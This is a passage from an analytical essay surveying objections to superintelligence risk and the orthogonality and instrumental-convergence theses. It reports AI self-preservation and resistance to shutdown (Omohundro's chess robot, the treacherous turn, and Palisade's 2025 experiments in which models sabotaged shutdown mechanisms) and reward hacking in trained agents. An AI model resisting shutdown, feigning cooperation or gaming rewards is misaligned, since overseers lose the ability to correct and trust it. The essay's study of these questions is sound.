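The comparison can be used against him. An artificial heart works because it pumps blood, even if, as O'Gorman remarks, it never skips a beat in terror. O'Gorman takes this to show that duplication is a matter of degree. For some activities, a simulation is also enough. A program that simulates a chess player's reasoning wins real games, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Designing a weapon or persuading an official seems more like playing chess in this respect.

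The usual reply to Searle is therefore that only behaviour matters, which is why Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) points out that computer-controlled cars and planes are already dangerous, whether or not the computers are conscious. Searle had already agreed that behaviour is enough if we want a computer to fly planes or win at chess. But he argued that if we fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, the malice has to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

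Whether the reply also covers motives depends on what "motive" means. It can mean something a person feels, or whatever lets us predict that she will try the back door if the front door is locked. The danger requires only a motive in the predictive sense. Hibbard gives the example of a machine that, without any ill will, changes the source of approval for its actions by modifying the humans who give it.

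Searle also leaves out the case that most worries Bostrom, a machine whose designers wanted something harmless but specified it badly. He finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human in sight, and he dismisses the idea that computers would set out to do so on their own. The philosopher Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises Searle's view as that computers are dangerous only if people misuse them, as we can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. But fires and reactors have also caused disasters that nobody intended.

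The reply doesn't establish that machines will have motives, even in the predictive sense. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it won't close an open window to do so. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that tries other means when one fails, including when people try to stop it. Whether a machine does this depends on how people build and train it, and Bostrom's theses about goals are supposed to give reasons to expect it.

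Searle stipulates that the man in the Chinese Room already gives perfect answers, so no improvement in performance could refute the argument. Better performance also could not refute a later version of the objection, in a 2024 post on Oxford University Press's blog, that attributing thought to a program is a category mistake however much computing power it has. For the same reason, these arguments give no grounds for predicting what machines will fail to do. Systems that carry out hours of computer work with little supervision must choose many of the intermediate steps themselves, so in late 2026 they behave to some extent as if they had motives, at least within the tasks they are given.

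### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three of the wholehearted sceptics in the 2012 symposium thought that intelligence is more than information processing. As Chalmers reports their views, each feared that AI would leave something out: the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture.

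Chalmers answers that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing, and that "understanding" can replace "intelligence" throughout. Evolution produced beings that understand, an emulated brain should understand what the original does, and systems that understand more should be better at creating systems that understand more still. If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain.

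Searle would deny that an emulated brain understands anything. Chalmers thinks that a system that functions exactly like a conscious brain would also be conscious, so he can accept a version of the argument that replaces behaviour with understanding. A reader who agrees with Searle can accept only the original version, which is about behaviour.

Chalmers acknowledges that adding an environment would require more computing resources. It might also take more time. A robot that had to grow up among people would learn at their pace, however fast its processor. Chalmers's argument that AI+ would lead to superintelligence within decades depends on fast design cycles. Simulating the environment at high speed would avoid the delay, but a simulated society could not discover facts about the real world that its builders had left out of the simulation.

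Heylighen also suggested that machines might run short of values, as they might run short of energy, and that this would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers finds only one reason to think so, which is that values need a rich environment, and an AI could have one.

The systems of 2026 are evidence against the stronger claims about bodies. They learned largely from text and images, mostly without controlling a body, and still became good at programming and mathematics. They fit the point about culture better, since they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A machine seems able to absorb much of a culture without growing up in it, though the performance of these systems does not show whether they understand it.

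### Bringsjord on the limits of computation

Selmer Bringsjord based his objection on the mathematics of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. The best-known is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Bringsjord argued that a system at the Turing level, meaning one that can do only what Turing machines can, can never create a system above that level. A series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will therefore never reach superintelligence. He also argued that humans are above the Turing level and that AI is confined to it, in which case AI could not even match humans.

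Chalmers points out that systems can differ in intelligence without differing in computational level. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be at the Turing level. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that level, so a superintelligence could be there too. Like McDermott's appeal to P ≠ NP, Bringsjord's argument requires far more of a superintelligence than the word ordinarily implies.

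Chalmers also thinks a Turing-level machine might be able to create something above that level. The theorems restrict what a computer can produce from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, a computer might still direct equipment to build a device that uses them.

Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans exceed the Turing level. Bringsjord has argued elsewhere from Gödel's theorem that they do, but Chalmers considers these arguments unsuccessful. Even if Bringsjord were right, engineers might be able to use whatever gives human brains their extra power, because brains are part of nature. This answer is weaker than the others because it includes no timetable. If thought depended on unknown physics that ordinary computers cannot simulate, Chalmers could no longer be so confident that we could emulate a brain within centuries.

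Tests cannot establish a mind's level of computational power, because for any finite list of questions, some Turing machine has the correct answers stored in advance. But ordinary computers now solve research-level problems in mathematics, so solving those problems does not require more than Turing-level computation. Even if Bringsjord's view of the human mind is true, we could infer little from it about what machines can do.

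### Whether intelligence is one thing

According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument is that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument might also work with a measure that humans had not devised.

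This is a good answer to the worry that the conclusion would be trivial, but it doesn't help anyone test the proportionality thesis, which requires a measure that still works far above the human level. If two machines both get full marks on a test written for people, the test can't measure how much they differ, even if the difference is large.

A high score may also mean less for a machine than for a person, since an AI may have some abilities without others that accompany them in people, as Chalmers acknowledged. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one kind of task do not establish broad ability, and that failure at seemingly obvious tasks does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale, and notes that predictions of an intelligence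 explosion sometimes rely on that assumption. Chalmers's version, which uses the capacities *G* and *H*, does not rely on it.

Pigliucci wrote his IEET piece after hearing Chalmers speak. Besides complaining about undefined terms, he accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power, giving no positive reasons for his premises, and allowing so many defeaters that the argument amounted to saying that something is true unless it isn't. Chalmers's published article largely answers these charges, because in it he argues for each premise without relying on a trend in computing power and limits what counts as a defeater.

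Pigliucci also argued that computers already far exceeded human minds in power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent, so power and speed were not the problem. He suggested that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way programs are, and took decades of disappointing AI research as a sign of this. He was right that speed alone is not enough. But developers have since combined much more computing power with better learning methods, and the lack of progress he cited has ended. The brain might still work differently from these programs, since two systems can do the same task by different means.

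### Chollet on environment and tools

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published the essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He objected to the picture of intelligence as a property of a brain in a jar, which someone could increase without changing anything else. In his view, intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. Yudkowsky responded point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

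Chollet first appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row, tails is as likely as heads to come next, so no method of prediction can beat guessing. Chollet infers that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems.

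Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods can learn many more of them than others. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule estimates the probability that the next flip will be heads as

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at ½ before any flips. If a biased coin then lands heads 146 times in 200, the estimate becomes 147/202, or about 0.73. A fixed estimate of 0.73 does slightly better on this coin, but badly on one that lands heads 7% of the time, where the rule's estimate would soon approach 7%. A person is more general still, because she would notice a coin repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, whereas the rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads at every flip. The theorem therefore does not rule out a useful kind of generality, or show that humans have the most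 of it.

Chollet also argues that children who grow up without human company do not acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky answers that humans are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his life about a machine with that much more size or speed. Similarly, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket doesn't mean that no human can reach the Moon.

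This seems right, but if the differences between people are a poor guide to what much greater intelligence could do, Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is weaker too.

Chollet's most important claim is that our ability to solve problems lies mostly in books, computers and institutions. He argues that it will take a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any one of us to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days was far better than any human. It used none of the human games and teaching on which every human master relies. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online, which suggests that groups of humans combine their intelligence inefficiently.

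Go suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well because a program can generate its own Go data, which avoids the bottlenecks that slow most research. Yudkowsky makes some allowance for these bottlenecks. He guesses that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold might speed up their progress only fiftyfold, still an enormous change, because they would have to wait for their computers. Chollet thinks faster brains would make no qualitative difference because brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had measured the effect of faster thinking on AI research.

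Chollet also claims that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has done so for long periods. This refutes Chollet's claim, but growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion. Chollet also observes that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as in the next fifty years. This is harder to dismiss, and it fits Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has been slow recently but blames human bureaucracies, which he doesn't think would hold back a single unified machine.

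In 2017 Chollet described every AI as extremely specialised, citing playing Go and sorting images into known categories as examples. General-purpose systems have since made this out of date. His point about dependence on tools and surroundings has held up better, since current systems rely on human writing, other software and enormous data centres. But a machine can use its tools more directly than a person can, so this dependence need not slow it down as much.

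### Dreyfus and Floridi on the value of progress

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, denied that early successes are evidence of eventual success. In 2012 he revived the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term for this mistake, the "first step fallacy". He argued that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on, because an unforeseen obstacle may lie ahead. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had made this mistake repeatedly. In his view, they had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme by looking for the rules and representations behind thought, which doomed the programme to fail. He also saw a religious longing for immortality in the excitement about the singularity, though this has no bearing on whether a singularity will happen.

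How strongly a success suggests that the whole project will succeed depends on where the obstacles might be. Suppose someone thinks a ten-step project has a 50% chance of containing one insurmountable obstacle, equally likely to be at any step. After one successful step, the chance that the obstacle lies ahead is still 47%, but after eight it is 17%. If an obstacle could only be at the last step, the first nine successes would be no evidence that the project will succeed. Dreyfus's warning is therefore strongest when people have taken few steps, or when the remaining steps differ in kind from the earlier ones.

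He was largely right about programs built from hand-written rules, since the most capable systems now come from machine learning. His claim that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI is very hard to maintain in 2026, when single systems do so many kinds of intellectual work. The warning still applies to the next stage, because machines can learn from human examples only up to about the human level. Success in approaching that level is therefore only weak evidence that they can go far beyond it.

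The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar point, which he credits to Dreyfus, that climbing a tree is the end of a journey and not the first step towards the Moon. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* he calls true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible". He mocks both the "Singularitarians" who expect it and the "AItheists", among them Searle, who think it logically impossible. He had made this case a year earlier in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*.

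Floridi objects that believers in superintelligence go from saying it could happen to treating it as a serious prospect. He compares this to planning on a ten-million-dollar inheritance because a relative you have never heard of could have died and left it to you. He also warns against extrapolation, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. He borrows a joke from The Economist, which notes that the average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and that at that rate turkeys would be larger than the planet within 6,000 years.

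Both points are correct, but Chalmers and Bostrom argue for more than a bare possibility, and a levelling-off is reassuring only if it comes early enough. Floridi's main reason for calling true AI implausible is that we understand too little about our own brains and intelligence to know how to begin building it. Chalmers had answered Aleksander's version of this argument by saying that engineers need not understand intelligence to produce it. The history of machine learning supports him, since developers have built very capable systems without fully understanding how they work.

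Floridi made one testable prediction, that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018. In 2015 he offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. The contest used the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person from their answers to questions. No program won the medal. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), Floridi wrote that no AI had ever passed the test, and that programs all kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. Systems that can converse on almost any subject have since made at least the remark about old tricks obsolete. But he considers passing the test necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, so a program that passed would not refute him.

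Floridi thinks that existing machines have exactly as much intelligence as an abacus, "i.e., zero", and that adding zeros will never produce more. In his view, they succeed because people have filled the world with data, sensors and software that suit machines. He considers it a revolution in itself that machines can now act successfully without being intelligent.

If he is right, a machine could also do great harm without intelligence, so its lack of intelligence is no reason to feel safe. His argument is reassuring only if machines cannot succeed outside surroundings that people have adapted to them. That described robot vacuum cleaners well, but today's systems can work with documents and programs that people wrote for one another, which means the adapted part of the world now includes much of an office worker's job. The claim is still somewhat plausible for physical work in places that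 nobody has prepared for machines.

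## From intelligence to danger: arguments about goals

A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still be harmless, or even do a great deal of good. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous therefore needs a second argument about what such a machine would try to do. Chalmers approached this question through a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Bostrom later proposed two theses about goals, and most of the debate since has been about them.

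### Hume and Kant

Chalmers uses "values" for all of a system's goals, desires and preferences, and admits that describing a machine in these terms may be a kind of anthropomorphism. On Hume's view, values are independent of reason. An agent can use reason to work out how to get what it wants, but not to decide what to want, so a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

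If Hume is right, a machine would not acquire better values just by becoming more intelligent. Its designers would have to supply good values and try to make sure that its successors kept them. If Kant is right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. They would also be harder to control, because a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its designers' values as irrational.

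Chalmers himself pointed out several gaps in the hopeful version. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and an intelligent machine need not have it. Even if intelligence constrains a system's values, it might not make them moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. People who discuss AI tend to assume a Humean design, in which goals are separate from reasoning, but he did not think it obvious that every AI, or even every human, is built that way.

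On the Humean view, a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. Chalmers says that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. If the system valued humans only as one kind of conscious life among others, he thinks their chances of survival would be unclear at best.

### The orthogonality thesis

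In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis, a version of the Humean idea that does not depend on Hume's theory. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one does not fix its position on the other.

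The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the claim that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

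He deals with morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to fully understand them.

Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom is sympathetic to this view but gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any belief. High intelligence might not lead an agent to acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or a machine might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, and still work effectively towards a goal.

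Bostrom's statement of the thesis includes the words "more or less", which allow for some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have room to store a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Omohundro's drives and instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already suggested a way to predict some of what a machine would do, even if it could have almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

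Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, he explained that the robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standards. Even if nobody gives it a fear of death or a love of wealth, it will try to prevent shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because all of these would let it play more chess.

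Part of Omohundro's argument comes from economics. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ever being better off. A trader could exploit similar preferences to take your money. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone exploited them. It would then be close to the ideal agent of economic theory, which assigns a value (a "utility") to each outcome and chooses whatever gives the highest utility on average. Such an agent would protect its utility function from change, because an agent that loved books, if altered to want to burn them, would then act against its original purpose.

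Bostrom accepted the underlying idea but was more cautious about how widely it applies. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and making the beliefs consistent takes effort. He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger. Most people have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do so.

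His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He says this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such things, and each has exceptions.

| Means | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy |
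| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones | Others may reward the agent for changing its goals |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would make better decisions | It may have reliable advisers, or learning may cost too much |
| Better technology | It could produce more from the same inputs | Development may cost more than the technology is worth |
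| More resources | It could turn matter and energy to almost any use | It may lack the technology to exploit them, or rivals may already hold them |

The sea squirt is an exception to the third row. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Omohundro (2016) thought the basic logic was obvious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the chess robot to friends, while people in his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed. The logic is simple for a robot that cares only about chess and plans far ahead. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether real machines will be like that.

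### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the two theses is an AI that makes paperclips. Only some of the steps in the story depend on them.

1. Developers build a capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By the orthogonality thesis, such a machine is possible. That anyone would build it, on purpose or by mistake, is a separate assumption.
2. The AI becomes superintelligent. Neither thesis supports this step, which needs the arguments about an intelligence explosion.
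3. It still wants only paperclips. This step uses both theses. By the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not bring a better goal. By instrumental convergence, the AI has a reason to protect the goal it has, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.
4. It avoids shutdown, improves its technology and gathers resources. This is instrumental convergence.
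5. It overcomes human resistance. Neither thesis establishes this, and Bostrom argues for it separately when he discusses how one project might gain a decisive advantage.
6. It turns everything within reach into paperclips, including us. This follows from a goal that assigns no value to anything else. Humans are made of usable matter and might also try to interfere.

The AI feels no malice at any point, so Searle's view that computers cannot have real motives is no reply to the story. It might also behave well for a long time. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. (In the book he calls this the "treacherous turn".)

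Asking for fewer paperclips would not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making exactly 32. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective, so it can raise its expected success by checking. If the chance of an undetected mistake starts at one in a hundred and each check makes it ten times smaller, it falls to one in a hundred thousand after three checks. It never reaches zero, so another check always has some value, and more resources allow more checks.

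The example works only if the AI gives up nothing it cares about by checking and has no better use for its time. Even a slight preference for leaving things alone would stop it after a few rounds. The example therefore shows that a modest goal is not automatically safe, but not that modest goals are generally dangerous.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) also stresses the words "could be". When Bostrom answers critics, he relies on the idea that a machine could be programmed with final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else.

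Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a somewhat stronger claim in 2013. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist. He then argued that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence we could create, directly or through other machines. These arguments bring the thesis closer to engineering, but they are still about what could be built.

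The thesis is still useful against one common reason for not worrying, that a superintelligent machine would be too clever to want anything as stupid as paperclips. If the thesis is true, we can't infer good goals from high intelligence alone. To show that bad goals are likely, one has to look at how people will build the machines.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this his main complaint. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book and related work, Goertzel (2015) remarks that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that admires Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this because it is so unlikely. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds will tend to have in the actual universe, since some kinds of intelligence may suit some goals much better than others.

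Goertzel breaks the argument for danger into three claims. The first is that there is a wide variety of possible minds that are more powerful than ours and indifferent to us. The second is that the AI systems we build, or their descendants, will be among them. The third is that advanced systems that are indifferent to humans will harm us. He accepts the first claim but is unsure about the third, because such systems might go somewhere else and leave us alone. The second claim is crucial, and he thinks its defenders often treat it as probable after showing only that it is possible. He grants that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds might well not care about us, but argues that we will build and teach the first advanced systems, and these will shape their successors.

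This is a strong objection to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible goals. But Bostrom also addresses likelihood. He thinks an AI that wants to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is so much simpler. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down as a formula. It is less clear for systems that learn from large amounts of human writing, since they also learn a good deal about human values, though they may not adopt them.

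Goertzel criticises instrumental convergence too. He argues that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals could be 90% of those a machine might realistically have, or 0.01%, and nobody knows which. He also doubts that the most successful machines would try to preserve themselves or their goals. If several AIs were competing, one that was free to build any successor might defeat a rival that would build only successors with its own identity and goals.

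That is a good reason to doubt that every powerful machine would keep its original goals. But it is not very reassuring, because such a contest would be won by the line of machines best at gaining power, with goals that nobody had chosen. Goertzel himself did not expect a simple contest of this sort.

### Would a superintelligence think about ethics?

Müller and Cannon published a more formal objection in 2021. In their account, the argument for danger has one premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be outside human control, and another that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first needs general intelligence, which covers all the important things humans can think about. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.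 They argue that a machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it would realise that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so. But it needs a standard for judging whether another goal would be better. If its goal is to maximise paperclips, it will judge each alternative by how many paperclips would result, and will usually keep the goal it has.

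Häggström describes exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser works out that agreeing yields more paperclips and rewrites its own goal for that reason, not because it has come to see that ecosystems matter more.

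Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Their opponents readily assume it will realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, so they ask why it would not realise just as easily that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that intelligence helps an agent reject false beliefs as well as find true ones, so a superintelligence would be less likely than we are to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means something like "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing all humans is bad when the number of wins stays the same.

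This depends on defining "bad" by the machine's own goal, which Müller and Cannon would reject. Häggström recognises that if there are objective moral truths, the machine might discover them and change its behaviour. He says this requires three things: there are such truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones held, would give all three together about a 34% chance.

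Häggström concedes that the Tall Order, if true, would defeat most of his reply. He also admits to some circularity. When someone suggested that a paperclip maximiser might come to see another goal as worthier, he had answered that its goal was then never really to maximise paperclips. He was assuming that stable final goals of that kind are possible, which is part of what he is defending. He therefore concludes only that the Tall Order, as long as it might be false, lowers the risk without removing it.

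Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might be bad for us. In his book, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed this morality would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and letting the machine have the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies. So Chalmers's expectation that supermoral machines would be benign needs a further assumption about what morality requires.

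In a 2017 chapter, "Superintelligence as Superethical", the philosopher Steve Petersen gave a different reason for hope. He argued that a superintelligence that has to learn complex goals must in effect reason about what its goals are. It would also see more clearly than we do that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so this reasoning might turn out to be ethical. The argument fits machines that learn their goals better than the paperclip maximiser. But even such a machine could think carefully about a vague goal and settle on an interpretation that disregards human interests, particularly if its training rewarded something slightly different from what its designers wanted.

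Häggström had reviewed a wider set of challenges in 2019, including logical puzzles about goals that refer to themselves and objections based on physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged that they raise real questions about how widely the two theses apply but are far from conclusive. Humans fit the theory poorly, since many people seem to have no fixed final goal. In his 2021 reply, Häggström suggests that this may be a sign of confusion rather than superior intelligence.

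He also credits Armstrong with a useful picture of the disagreement, in which a machine's goal moves through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects and improves. On the orthogonality thesis, the goal could settle almost anywhere, while on the Tall Order it always ends at the same place. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, some good for us and some terrible, and designers would then have to start the machine near a good one.

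### From useful to catastrophic

Most early critics attacked the orthogonality thesis. More recent ones have concentrated on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use the name for three different claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
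- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument for danger depends on the third. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and power, but few would do serious harm to get a lot of either, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence.

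The paperclip maximiser example gets from the first claim to the third because the machine has only one goal, so it never has to give up anything else it values. An agent with many goals would face such trade-offs, but the usual reply is that its goals might still be slightly wrong. Thorstad answers that it matters how wrong they are. A machine that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from the ones we want it to have, but it would hardly be a threat. The danger requires a machine that places far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or one that could gain so much of something else it values that the gain would outweigh our loss.

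Several researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places, which gives three possible endings. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and in four of them the best ending is inside the room, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. If the room had nine places, the best ending would be inside it in nine cases out of ten.

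Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\* is the total reward the agent can get from there if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might care about. In the example with two places, power is 2 in the shutdown state, the average of 1, 2 and 3. It is higher at the entrance to the room, about 2.7, because the agent can choose the better of two places.

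The first of Thorstad's three objections is that "power" here means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that in order to save whales. The second is that redrawing the options can reverse the result. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With ten such states and two places in the room, the best ending is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible machine may treat one way of counting sheep as much like another, in which case counting options tells us little about what it will do.

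Thorstad's third objection is that agents do not get their values by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Goertzel made much the same point about random minds, and the objection seems right. How a machine's training resembles or differs from a decent upbringing is a factual question, and we can't answer it by counting possible values.

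The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related result in "Instrumental divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that a few constraints on what artificial agents might desire severely limit the number of instrumentally convergent goals. Gallow does find that agents have some tendency to keep their options open. Disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving the machine with fewer agents to interact with, but humans can also close off a machine's options by turning it off. Which consideration matters more would depend on what the machine desires and how much of a threat humans pose to it, so general arguments about agents are not enough to settle the question.

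### What trained systems have done

Small experiments have long shown that trained systems sometimes pursue goals their designers did not intend. In one case Thorstad collects, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it began collecting them and ignored the chests. These systems were very simple, and Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean.

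He tested this on the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when working on a task by itself with the means to take shortcuts, since people who can explain why cheating is wrong sometimes cheat.

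A few experiments have tested models' behavior as well as their statements. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, sometimes despite instructions not to interfere. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The results resemble Omohundro's chess robot on a small scale. They also fit his definition of a drive as something that people can counteract, though evidently not always successfully.

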